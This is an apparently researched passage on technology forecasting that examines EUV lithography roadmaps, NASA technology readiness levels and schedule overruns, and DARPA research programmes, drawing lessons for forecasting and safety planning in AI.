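Experts' lists of the problems changed much less than the dates they forecast. VerWey's account of the mid-2000s lists the power and lifetime of the light source, defects in the masks, protection of the masks from dirt, the optics, and the resist. Lin (2006), in *Sober view on extreme ultraviolet lithography*, listed nearly the same problems. Wurm, Goodwin and Yun (2009), in *Next–Generation Lithography*, reported that the field's annual symposium had named the light source as the main concern for the third year running, followed by masks and then resists. Nanowerk's *2012 EUVL Symposium sees steady progress towards EUVL introduction in high-volume manufacturing* (2012) reported the same three concerns, again with the light source first. Semiconductor Digest's *EUVL Focus* (2015) still included all three among its examples of unsolved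 problems.

VerWey divides a lithography system into four parts: the exposure machine, the masks, the resist and the measuring equipment. A list of the light source, masks and resists includes something from three of the four, so it was very likely to include the real obstacle. That makes naming the obstacle less impressive than it looks. The ranking was a riskier claim, and it held up well. Experts had ranked the light source first since about 2006, and it was still the main obstacle in 2017.

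Some of the details were wrong. Wurm and colleagues wrote that the industry had consistently underestimated resists, and that for years its measurements of their sensitivity had been off by a factor of almost two. "Defect-free masks" turned out to be too strict a requirement because, they explained, mask makers could hide the remaining defects under the pattern if inspectors could map them. Engineers were still improving sources, masks and resists when Hogan (2019) reported in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is* that EUV was finally ready. These improvements were more matters of degree than thresholds to pass. A more sensitive resist, for example, needs less light.

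The experts could measure the power of the light source, which determines how many wafers a machine can process in an hour and therefore whether EUV is worth the money. In 2009 manufacturers required 180 watts, for about 100 wafers an hour. By 2017 they required 250 watts, for 125 wafers an hour, according to EE Times' *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. The power required for each hourly wafer rose only from 1.8 watts to 2, so the engineers had judged the physical requirement well. Most of the increase in total power came from customers wanting faster machines.

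Developers of EUV light sources were far too optimistic about when they would meet their power targets. In early 2009 a source of the type that eventually succeeded could sustain about 4 watts, yet Wurm and colleagues reported confidence that one would come close to 100 watts by the middle of that year. In March 2011 one group of developers aimed for 250 watts by December (ElectroIQ 2011), but in 2012 the actual figure was about 25 watts. The marketing director of ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, joked that earlier in the decade the date for reaching 250 watts "was always next year". ASML demonstrated that power in July 2017.

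Extrapolating from the measurements would have given a better forecast than the promises did. Power rose from 4 watts in early 2009 to 25 watts in 2012, and at the same percentage growth rate it would have reached 250 watts in 2016 or 2017. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, uses only two points, and may compare figures from different kinds of test, so its close match with the actual date is partly luck. But anyone could have done it in 2012, when specialists still expected production within a few years.

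Volume production began about two years after the 250-watt demonstration. ASML had an industrial version of the light source by the end of 2017, according to EUV Litho (2018). New Electronics' *Power source problem solved for EUV* reported that the remaining task was to make the machines reliable enough to run nearly all the time. Earlier milestones were much less useful for predicting when volume production would begin.

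| Milestone | Year | Years until volume production |
|---|---|---|
| ASML ships its first prototype machines | 2006 | 13 |
| Researchers make the first test chips | 2008 | 11 |
| ASML ships a preproduction machine | 2010 | 9 |
| ASML ships its first production machine | 2013 | 6 |
| The light source reaches 250 watts | 2017 | 2 |

The 2013 milestone came well before production, even though ASML called the machine a production system. The name described the machine's purpose, but the light source was still far too weak to make it economical. The 250-watt milestone was more useful because it measured light-source power, which was holding customers back, and because chip makers had settled on it before anyone reached it. This is only one case, so other milestones of this kind may not work as well. Forecasting production more than two years ahead would also have required an earlier signal, such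 as the rise from 25 to 80 watts.

### Chips without the supposed prerequisites

The most damaging evidence against the milestone method is that Intel reached its goal on time without the supposed prerequisite, EUV. The 2001 edition of the ITRS said that conventional lithography fell short of what the 45 nm generation and later ones would need. In 2003, Intel planned to make its 32 nm chips with EUV. It began making them in 2009, as planned, but with the older light, and its date for EUV turned out to be 14 years too early.

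The bypass was a set of improvements to 193 nm lithography. Engineers put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They also used multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern between two or more masks and exposes the wafer several times. This was slow and expensive, but it worked for much longer than most people had expected. VerWey reports ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with 193 nm light and nine with EUV. Chipmakers could therefore make such chips without EUV, but they needed it to make them cheaply.

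The bypass also helped cause the delay. VerWey found that by the early 2000s the success of the older method had made EUV less urgent. A milestone can therefore be late because people found another route to the goal and lost interest in the original route.

The industry never adopted two other items on the roadmap. Manufacturers expected 157 nm lithography in 2005, then 2007, then 2009, and then dropped it. The 2001 contributors had identified its problems correctly, including the poor quality and supply of the calcium fluoride crystals for its lenses. They also expected factories to move from wafers 300 mm across to 450 mm ones in about 2013, because a larger wafer holds more chips. Allan (2010) put the change at 2014 to 2016. Chip makers still use 300 mm wafers.

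In about 2006, 157 nm lithography and EUV looked much alike to outsiders. Each had a well-understood list of obstacles and a date that kept slipping, but only EUV was ever used to make chips for sale. Experts were also poor at picking winners. In 1997 a task force at SEMATECH, the US chip industry's research consortium, ranked the candidates to replace conventional lithography and put EUV fourth. The industry abandoned the three methods ranked above it. The lists of obstacles were useful for deciding what to work on and what to watch, but they were little help in deciding which route would succeed.

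### Node names

A *node* is the label of a chip generation, such as 7 nm. In 2001 it was defined as the half-pitch of that generation's memory chips. But processors and memory chips were already shrinking at different rates, and processor makers kept reducing the number by about 30% each generation while the actual dimensions shrank more slowly. In a typical "7 nm" processor, the half-pitch of the finest wires is about 20 nm, and no important dimension is 7 nm.

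Each new node should also double the number of transistors in a given area, but this stopped happening in about 2008, according to *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*. A forecast that "7 nm chips" would arrive in a given year could therefore come true just because a company chose that name. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", which moved it up a generation in name without changing the chip. The new name was arguably fairer, because the process was about as dense as competitors' 7 nm processes.

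In 2020 H.-S. Philip Wong and colleagues proposed replacing the node label with the densities of logic transistors, memory, and the connections between the two. Outsiders can check these by cutting a chip open and examining it under a microscope, so they would be harder to game than a label, although a company could still report only the densest part of its chip. Manufacturers have kept the old labels. AI benchmarks are open to similar problems, and nobody can check an AI system's abilities by physically inspecting it.

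### Did the roadmap make itself true?

Some of the industry's accuracy may have come from the roadmap itself. Allan quotes the roadmap's glossary, which says that some people see Moore's law as a "self-fulfilling" prophecy. A new generation of chips needs masks, resists, machines and design software at the same time, and no supplier wants to spend heavily on its part if the others will be late. A shared date reduces that risk. It also gives competitors a date to beat, and by 2001 new generations were arriving about every two years instead of every three.

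Moore's law had already held for 27 years when the first edition of the roadmap appeared in 1992, which limits how much of the trend the roadmap can explain. Belief in the law could have influenced companies before then, but it is also hard to say exactly what came true. In a 2006 history, *Establishing Moore's Law*, Ethan Mollick pointed out that memory chips and microprocessors, the products by which people came to judge the law, were unknown when Moore first stated it. If people can choose which chips to count after the fact, the trend will look steadier than it was. Mollick also credited foreign competition with much of the industry's sustained pace.

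EUV shows that a shared expectation can do little when nobody knows how to solve the problem. It arrived ten years late even though companies shared a target date and a list of obstacles and had a great deal of money. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together committed $6 billion to ASML, and by some estimates the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2017. Coordination probably sped up work on the white and yellow cells, where suppliers mainly needed to know when to be ready, but helped much less with the red cells, which had no known solution.

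The ITRS ended with its 2015 edition. The engineering association IEEE replaced it with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which is based more on what computer systems will need and less on shrinking transistors. By then only a few companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, so there was less need for a plan to coordinate a large industry.

### What a public AI roadmap might do

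A public roadmap for AI could speed up AI in the same way, though probably by less, because AI companies can try new training methods without waiting for suppliers to develop new equipment, and they already compete on public benchmarks. The largest effect might be on suppliers of chips, memory and electricity, who need years of notice and would invest more confidently if they trusted a common schedule. Marking problems with no known solution in red, as the ITRS did, would also show every developer where a breakthrough would be most valuable. The ITRS was partly meant to do this, but for AI it might be a reason not to publish a roadmap.

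The effect would depend on what the roadmap contained. The ITRS contributors tried to describe barriers without endorsing solutions, and an AI roadmap could similarly list dangerous capabilities and their warning signs while leaving out the technical routes. The ITRS also had a working group on environment, safety and health that dealt with every other group's field, and in 2001 it called for faster ways to assess new chemicals so that safety checks could keep up with their introduction. An AI roadmap could have rows for safety measures too. They might state which monitoring methods developers need before they build a system with a certain ability, with the cell coloured red if no such method exists. These rows would do little to speed up AI, and they would show where safety work was furthest behind.

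The chip industry's record can't show how accurate a roadmap for transformative AI would be. The ITRS contributors were forecasting better versions of a product their companies already made, with decades of measurements to draw on, and most of their trouble came when they had to predict something new. NASA has to do that more often, because a space mission may depend on instruments that nobody has flown. Its engineers rate the maturity of each technology on a scale, and they have records of how long the remaining steps took.

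## NASA technology readiness levels and schedule overruns

Since the 1980s NASA engineers have rated new technologies on a scale of *technology readiness levels* (TRLs). The rating depends on what engineers have built and how closely their tests resembled real use. The scale originally had seven levels, and John Mankins of NASA extended it to nine in 1995. The US Department of Defense, the European Space Agency and the European Union later adopted versions of it.

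Suppose physicists find a crystal that responds to faint infrared light, and a team wants to use it in the camera of a space telescope.

| Level | What engineers have shown | The infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle | The crystal responds to infrared light |
| 2 | An idea for using it | An engineer sketches a camera |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A single pixel works in an experiment |
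| 4 | Parts working together in a laboratory | A rough assembly takes a picture on a bench |
| 5 | Parts working in a relevant environment | The assembly works in a cold vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A prototype working in a relevant environment | A nearly complete camera works in the chamber and survives shaking like that of a launch |
| 7 | A prototype working in space | A test satellite carries the prototype |
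| 8 | The finished system passing its tests | The actual camera passes every test on the telescope |
| 9 | The finished system working on a mission | The telescope sends back images |

A "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions that matter for the mission, such as the cold and vacuum of space. Most projects skip level 7, which is a prototype test in space. According to the National Academies, NASA would normally run such a test only if the mission depends on the technology and the risk is fairly high. The small rover on the Mars Pathfinder mission was a test of this kind for later rovers of the same design. Level 7 therefore isn't a prerequisite for level 8, even though it comes first on the scale.

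Level 6 matters most for schedules. At a project's preliminary design review, the team must show that its design can meet the mission's requirements at acceptable cost and risk. NASA commits to a budget and a launch date soon afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends that every critical technology reach level 6 by this review. In *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2020), GAO argued, consistent with NASA's own engineering policy, that this reduces the risks of later work.

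### Overruns by starting level

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) measured how well the levels predict delays. For each of 28 NASA programmes, they had the readiness level at the start, the first estimate of its duration, and its actual duration. Because a programme uses many technologies, they took the cost-weighted average of its components' levels and rounded down, so that 4.62 became 4. They expressed each overrun as a percentage of the first estimate.

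| Starting level | Mean overrun | Largest overrun, from a fitted curve | Average outcome of a 60-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% | 107 months |
| 5 | 57% | 118% | 94 months |
| 6 | 20% | 67% | 72 months |
| 7 | 19% | 38% | 71 months |
| 8 | 7% | 21% | 64 months |

A five-year plan that began at level 4 therefore took almost nine years on average, while one that began at level 7 took about six. The mean overrun falls most between levels 5 and 6, which supports GAO's choice of level 6. But each level had only about six programmes, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of that fall.

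Dubos and colleagues also worked out how much time managers should add to a first estimate. They calculated that a project at level 6 would need an extra 43% to have an 80% chance of finishing on time, so a 60-month plan would become 86 months. They assumed that overruns follow a bell curve and estimated the standard deviation as a quarter of the range. That shortcut suits samples of about 30, but the range of six observations typically covers only about 2.5 standard deviations, so the extra time should probably be just over 50%.

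### How much the level explains

The curve that Dubos and colleagues fitted to the five mean overruns has an R² of 0.94, which means it accounts for 94% of the variation among those means. But averaging had already removed the differences between programmes that started at the same level, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can easily come close to five points that fall fairly steadily.

A manager wants to know about one programme, but overruns varied widely between programmes. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues were surprised to find this at levels 4 and 5. Their suggested explanation, which they had no data to check, was that the managers of those programmes had allowed plenty of spare time in the first estimate.

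*Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) re-examined the same 28 programmes. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reports the main statistical objections. Conrow's own regression of schedule change on the underlying data gave an R² of only 0.26. When Conrow repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues and adjusted for the small number of data points, the results were 0.52 and 0.02.

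The published averages and ranges also point to a much weaker relationship than 0.94. If each level had the same number of programmes, the starting level would account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in overruns. That is still useful for planning many projects, but it leaves a wide range of possible outcomes for any one of them.

Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, also objected to any arithmetic with the levels, because they are ranks, like first and second place in a race, and the steps between them need not be equal. Averaging them can also hide the part that will cause the delay. A programme that spends half its money on level 8 parts and half on level 4 parts has an average of 6, but it can't launch until the level 4 parts are ready. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest the lowest level might be a better summary. Dubos and colleagues had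 considered this, but preferred a measure that reflected each component's importance to the budget.

Conrow tried to turn the ranks into a measure of maturity by asking experts to compare each pair of levels. On his scale, level 6 scores about 2.9 out of 9, so a technology at that level still has most of its maturing ahead. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that experts can say clearly what a statement such as "level 9 is 2.5 times more mature than level 6" means. They would rather ask about something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule.

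More fundamentally, the levels record what a technology has achieved and leave out how difficult the remaining work is. A technology at level 6 may still need years of expensive development, while one at level 2 may be easy to bring into use. Conrow advised managers never to assess risk from readiness levels alone.

### Times between levels

El-Khoury and Kenley analysed how long 19 aeronautical technologies took to move from one readiness level to the next. Earlier researchers had collected the times by interviewing NASA staff, some of whom could not remember exact dates. The data include only successes: 12 technologies that reached level 9, and seven whose records stop at level 6.

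The 12 technologies took between 1.3 and 19 years to get from level 6, a working prototype, to level 9, with a median of just over five years. The time remaining after the prototype stage therefore varied more than tenfold.

El-Khoury and Kenley found that the standard deviation of the remaining time was more than ten years at level 5 but only 5.6 years at level 6. They took this as support for waiting until a technology is mature before building a product around it. But the sharp fall depends on one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. The tiltrotor took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation barely falls, from about 4.6 years at level 5 to 4.4 at level 6.

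Technologies that climbed quickly through the first few levels tended to keep climbing quickly up to level 5, but their early speed was almost no help in predicting their speed after level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest this may be because a technology changes hands at about that point, from laboratory researchers to a team building a working system. Their best method of forecasting a technology's later steps from its early pace reduced the typical error by 15% compared with using the median for every technology. They warn that even this gain may be luck, given the size of the sample.

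The fast and slow worlds example in the section on probability assumed that reaching one milestone early makes the next more likely to come early. The NASA data suggest that this can be true within a stage of development but stop being true when the kind of work changes.

### NASA's projects since 2009

GAO has assessed NASA's largest projects almost every year since 2009. In *NASA* (2014), GAO found that the share with mature technologies by the preliminary design review had risen from 29% in 2010 to 63%. The share was 71% (12 of 17) in 2020 and 82% (nine of 11) in GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024).

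Launches did not become more punctual over the same period. In *NASA* (2018), GAO reported an average launch delay of 12 months, the longest in ten years of assessments. Nine of the 17 projects in development had gone further over budget or schedule in the previous year. Four of the nine had technical problems that risky management decisions made worse, two had trouble assembling and testing the spacecraft, and three were affected by outside factors, such as problems with a launch rocket. The average delay rose to about 13 months in 2019.

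The average delay doesn't show that the level 6 rule fails, because a few projects dominate it. In 2020, the James Webb Space Telescope accounted for 81 of the 223 months of delay across 18 projects. Without it, the average would have been about eight months instead of 12. Cost overruns are similarly concentrated. GAO found in *NASA* (2025) that three of 53 projects caused almost half of all cost overruns since 2009.

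There is also a long lag. Projects that NASA had approved in 2014 or earlier accounted for 209 of those 223 months, so better practice at later reviews could hardly have affected the total yet. (Older projects have also had more time to fall behind.)

The latest figures are better. GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that only two of 18 projects had slipped in the past year, by one month each, and that one had launched three months early. Cumulative delays came to 14 years, or about nine months per project. But NASA was still reviewing several Moon projects, so some delays may not yet appear in the total.

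Two projects, an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft and a solar-powered electric propulsion system, account for almost eight of the 14 years. Both are technology demonstrations, and in 2020 GAO left them out of its count for the level 6 rule because neither project planned to mature its technologies by the review. This is some evidence for the rule, though NASA also blamed the aircraft's contractor and overoptimistic planning.

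The Roman space telescope is evidence against a link between late technology maturity and schedule overruns. GAO reported that Roman's team brought the last of its nine critical technologies to readiness level 6 in 2022, more than two years after the preliminary design review. Yet in July 2026 NASA was aiming to launch the telescope that August, two months before the original date, although its official commitment was still May 2027.

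NASA's planned Moon landing may provide another test. GAO noted that the lander proposals relied on fairly immature technologies. SpaceX's plan for landing astronauts requires storing fuel in orbit and transferring it between spacecraft there, and as of May 2026 the company had not shown that it could do this.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb met the level 6 rule and still launched many years late. In January 2007, reviewers from outside the project judged nine of its ten new technologies mature. The tenth, a cooler for one of the instruments, followed in April, before the preliminary design review in March 2008. NASA then planned to launch in 2013, about six and a half years after the 2007 technology review. Webb launched in December 2021, almost 15 years after that review.

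NASA repeatedly delayed the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope. The official schedule it adopted in 2009 set the launch for June 2014. GAO attributed the delays before 2011 to technical and management problems, a contractor's performance, small financial reserves and badly timed funding. NASA then moved the launch to October 2018, and later to March 2021. In January 2020 the project's own analysis estimated a 12% chance of meeting the March 2021 date, so that date was a target and would have been badly misleading as a forecast.

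Many of Webb's later delays arose when engineers assembled and tested its parts. GAO, in *NASA* (2019), named this work as a main reason NASA's overall record had worsened. During a test that simulated launch noise, fasteners came off the sunshield cover. Technicians had also damaged valves in the propulsion system by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. Neither problem meant that the 2007 reviewers had been wrong about the new technologies.

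Engineers rate each technology separately, so the ratings leave out most of the work of combining them. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, and the two in any pair might interfere with each other even if each works alone. The finished spacecraft also contains thousands of ordinary parts that nobody rates as new. Researchers have proposed a separate scale of *integration readiness levels* for the connections between components. El-Khoury and Kenley criticise a formula that combines this scale with technology readiness levels for overlooking how critical each component is.

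A milestone forecast should therefore list integration as a separate prerequisite. For example, Besiroglu counted coherence over long tasks and an understanding of images and sound among the capabilities AI was missing. An AI system might have each of these but be unable to use them together.

### Who decides what is ready

GAO's figure of nine projects out of 11 comes from the projects' own assessments, and a team that wants approval has a reason to rate its technologies generously. A team can also meet the rule by declaring fewer of its technologies critical.

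GAO defines a critical technology as one that is new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs to do its job on time and within budget. Project teams interpret this definition differently. GAO compared Lucy, a mission to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, with ICON, a satellite that studied the upper atmosphere. ICON's team counted a technology as critical because its environment was new, but Lucy's team did not count its solar array, even though it would operate in an environment where nobody had used one before.

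After Lucy launched in 2021, one of its two solar arrays failed to latch open. The likely cause was a slack cord in the mechanism that unfolds the array. That problem has little to do with the new environment, so calling the array critical might not have prevented the failure. Lucy has continued its mission.

The average number of critical technologies per project fell from 4.9 in 2009 to 2.1 in 2020. GAO thought that projects might be taking fewer technical risks, but that subjective decisions about which technologies to count as critical could also have contributed.

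The shorter lists could explain much of the apparent improvement. Suppose each critical technology has an independent 80% chance of reaching level 6 in time. A project with 4.5 of them, the average in 2010, would meet the rule about 37% of the time, and one with 2.1 would meet it about 63% of the time. The share meeting the rule would rise by 26 percentage points even if engineers got no better at preparing their technologies. The actual rise from 2010 to 2014 was 34 points.

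Teams can also disagree about what makes an environment "relevant". A vacuum chamber reproduces some conditions of space, but a test lasting a few weeks may miss damage that builds up over years. The solar arrays of Boeing's 702 communications satellites were at level 6 when the satellites began to launch in 1999. The arrays lost power in orbit, probably because vapour from the satellites' materials fogged the mirrors that directed sunlight onto the arrays. Insurance claims for six satellites came to $1.04 billion.

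One remedy is a common procedure for assessing readiness levels. Leete, Romero and colleagues, in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, describe assessments of 14 science instruments, and by 2020 NASA was drafting agency-wide guidance. Another remedy is to have people from outside the project decide the rating, which makes it harder to inflate. Webb had such a review, but it did not prevent the delays because the reviewers judged only individual technologies.

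Outside reviewers can be more useful when they examine the whole plan. In 2023 NASA appointed an independent board to review Mars Sample Return, a mission to bring Martian rocks to Earth, before committing to a budget and date. The board raised a wide range of problems, and NASA postponed the commitment and looked for cheaper designs.

A team whose technology isn't ready can also delay its review. DART, which crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022, had postponed its preliminary design review by two months, partly to allow more time to develop its thruster (GAO, *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*, 2018). This is how the rule should work, because the project doesn't commit until the technology is ready.

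### Readiness levels for AI

Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). Their version runs from 0 to 9, and a system must pass a review before it moves up a level. Its developers keep a short "card" that records its purpose, data, tests and known weaknesses. Unlike NASA's scale, theirs includes planned moves back to lower levels. For example, a system already in use may return to level 4 if the data it receives no longer resemble its training data.

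In 2020, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated AI technologies separately at different degrees of generality for AI Watch, a European Commission monitoring project. A robot that vacuums a flat floor is at level 9, because millions of homes already have one. A robot that could clean any room in any home would be at a much lower level. A single rating for "cleaning robots" would hide this difference.

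Both approaches work best when a system has a specific job. NASA's engineers rate a camera for a particular mission, so they can list the conditions it will face. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, and people invent more after its release. The same model might be at level 9 for drafting letters and level 4 for running a chemistry laboratory without help. Rating every use would take an enormous amount of testing, and developers would have to repeat much of it for each new version.

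The early levels may also give less warning for AI. Engineers building a space camera know what they are trying to make and can watch it improve. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so an ability might go from absent to usable between one version and the next without anyone seeing it at levels 3 to 5.

Readiness levels pose a larger problem for safety planning because they measure reliable use, and some dangers require much less reliability. A planner who waited for level 8 or 9 would act too late to address those dangers. For example, a model with a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt would be far too unreliable to sell as a product, but someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

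### Using NASA's record for AI forecasts

Dubos and colleagues measured overruns for programmes that started at level 4 or above, but some prerequisites for transformative AI may still be at levels 1 to 3. Extending their curve to level 2 gives an average overrun of about 270%, so a ten-year plan would take 37 years. Their data included no programmes at that level to check this against. GAO has said that nobody can estimate how long a satellite will take while its critical technologies are at such an early stage.

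The data also don't show that raising a technology's readiness shortens delays. Programmes that start with immature technologies may be more complex or ambitious in other ways, which could cause some of the overrun. The records also mostly describe projects that NASA chose because it thought it could finish them. NASA cancelled only three of the 52 projects that GAO listed as having ended development since its assessments began. AI researchers abandon ideas far more often, and an abandoned idea has no completion date to compare with its forecast.

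AI forecasters may gain most by copying the method of Dubos and colleagues, who grouped past estimates by how mature the technology was when each estimate was made, then used the errors to correct new estimates. For each forecast, they could record whether the AI technique was only an idea, a laboratory result or a working prototype at the time. The EUV forecasts of 2003 to 2006, with overruns of between 86% and 167%, would fit into such a record.

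It would also need forecasts of research that might fail completely, which NASA's major projects seldom provide. DARPA funds much more of such research, including several attempts to build AI systems that would meet goals it had set in advance.

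## DARPA programme milestones in speech, translation and autonomous driving

DARPA pays universities and companies to attempt research that may well fail. According to *The DARPA Model*, the agency's programme managers serve only three to five years, outside organisations do all the research under contract, and the agency readily ends projects that aren't working. A manager typically divides a programme into phases, each ending in a numerical test. The result informs a "go/no-go" decision on whether to fund the next phase, drop a team or end the programme.

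George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, drew up a list of questions that every proposal had to answer, and the agency still uses it. The first question is what the researchers are trying to do, stated without jargon, and the last is what "mid-term and final 'exams'" will check for success.

DARPA sets deliberately hard target dates for these exams. In Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*, Prem Natarajan of the research contractor BBN said that every DARPA project "looks unrealistic when we start it". The dates therefore matter less here than whether teams that passed had the ability DARPA wanted and whether useful products followed.

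### A thousand words in five years

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to Speech Understanding Research, and Roberts planned to follow it with a second five-year programme.

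The best system at the end of the programme was Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) compares Harpy's results with the original goals.

| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, and cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Room | Quiet | A computer terminal room |
| Tuning for each speaker | Slight | 20 training sentences |
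| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Permitted language | An artificial grammar and a narrow task | Requests to a document-retrieval system |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

Harpy did this with a prebuilt network containing every sentence the grammar allowed and the ways of pronouncing each word. The network took 13 hours of computer time to build. When someone spoke, Harpy compared the sounds with paths through the network from left to right, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one at each step.

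The grammar made this possible by limiting which words could come next at each point in a sentence to an average of 33, out of a vocabulary of 1,011. A seven-word sentence therefore had very roughly 40 billion possibilities, compared with a billion trillion if any word could follow any other. Harpy could not recognise a sentence outside its grammar, however clearly someone said it.

The 1971 goal called for an artificial grammar but set no limit on how restrictive it could be, and other teams chose looser ones. BBN's travel-planning system allowed an average of 196 next words and misunderstood 56% of its test sentences. A system from the System Development Corporation allowed 105 and misunderstood 76%, so the grammar was clearly not the only difference. A fairer comparison is Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other system, which misunderstood 9% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26% with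 one that allowed 46 next words. (Each figure comes from only about two dozen sentences, so the difference is about four sentences.)

In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called the project one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. Reddy had led the Carnegie Mellon group, but others, including the speech scientist Dennis Klatt in a 1977 review, agreed that Harpy met the goals. The steering committee wrote in its summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), that the project had shown that computers could understand connected speech.

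DARPA nevertheless cancelled the second five years. Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and the National Research Council reports that some researchers, including managers at DARPA, thought the programme had failed. J.C.R. Licklider, who had twice run the computing office, said later that it had met its main objectives but "that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device.

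Both sides had a case. Harpy met the goal as written, and its builders didn't need to cheat, because the wording allowed a very narrow grammar. But a manager who still had Roberts's original aim in mind would have seen a machine that let five people request documents in set phrases.

The exam was also a poor guide to which technique would lead to products. In 1974 James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, had demonstrated Dragon, a system based on the probability that one sound or word follows another. Across a range of tasks it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for its predecessor, but it ran five to ten times slower. Harpy borrowed Dragon's idea of a single network but left out those probabilities, which later became central to commercial speech recognition. (Harpy's method of discarding weak paths also survived in later systems.)

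In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", in a letter that Olive quotes in *Language Research at DARPA*. For ordinary users, he was right. Dragon Systems, which James and Janet Baker founded in 1982, released a general-purpose dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words in July 1997, 21 years after Harpy passed DARPA's test.

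### A vehicle that passed its demonstrations

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade in pursuit of machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a layered plan. Better chips would make faster computers possible, the computers would run better software for vision, speech and reasoning, and the software would go into military applications. Each layer had its own timeline, and the applications depended on all the layers below them.

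One application was a driverless scout vehicle that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h. The planners estimated that its vision system would need a computer small enough to fit on board that could run at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what the machines of 1983 could manage. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the vehicle, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable and then made their figures about 20% more demanding. They objected, and he settled for something in between.

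The vehicle did well in its public demonstrations. In May 1985 it followed a kilometre of fairly straight paved road at about 3.5 km/h. That November it handled a sharp bend and turned round at a junction. In November 1987 it averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h faster than DARPA required, and steered around plastic dustbins in the road.

The next day a review panel visited the test site. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but judged the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, long before it could do what the 1983 plan described.

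Preparing for demonstrations had come to dominate the work, which Roland and Shiman call "the tyranny of the demonstration". Martin Marietta, the main contractor, could not risk a public failure, so its engineers looked for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through the next test. One of their road-following programs assumed that the ground was flat. Another company's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so its developers could not test it in a car park. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the whole track.

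The plan had also assumed that the layers would mature together, but the vehicle's engineers started before the vision researchers who were supposed to supply them. Some of those researchers had no contract until almost two years after DARPA announced the programme. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their goals, but vision fell well short, and progress in speech and language could not make up for the vision the vehicle lacked.

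Combining the parts was almost as hard as inventing them. Carnegie Mellon had agreed to assemble other teams' vision software into one system, but the components were difficult to connect and often failed outside the laboratory, so it wrote most of what it needed itself. This supports treating integration as a separate prerequisite, as NASA's experience also suggests.

Other parts of Strategic Computing were more useful. The navy got two planning systems, and the US military used DART, a scheduling program, to move troops and equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. The navy had helped to define its systems and tested them at a working headquarters, while the army had shown little interest in the vehicle. A forecaster predicting which applications would reach users might have learned more from how involved each service was than from the demonstrations.

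### From seven miles to 132

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA later returned to driverless vehicles by offering a $1 million prize to the team whose vehicle was fastest to complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert without human help.

On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles entered this first Grand Challenge and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, getting stuck after a little over seven miles, about 5% of the course. On 8 October 2005, 19 months later, five vehicles completed a new 132-mile course. Stanford's Stanley finished in just under seven hours and won the prize, by then $2 million. A rebuilt Sandstorm came second.

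The 2004 result was a very poor guide to how much progress was still needed. A long course with a pass-or-fail result makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance of a race-ending error in every mile. If it averages one such error every 20 miles, it has about a 0.1% chance of completing 132 miles. If engineers make it about ten times more reliable, with one error every 190 miles, the chance rises to 50%. Distance between failures would have been a better milestone than finishing, because observers could have tracked it throughout.

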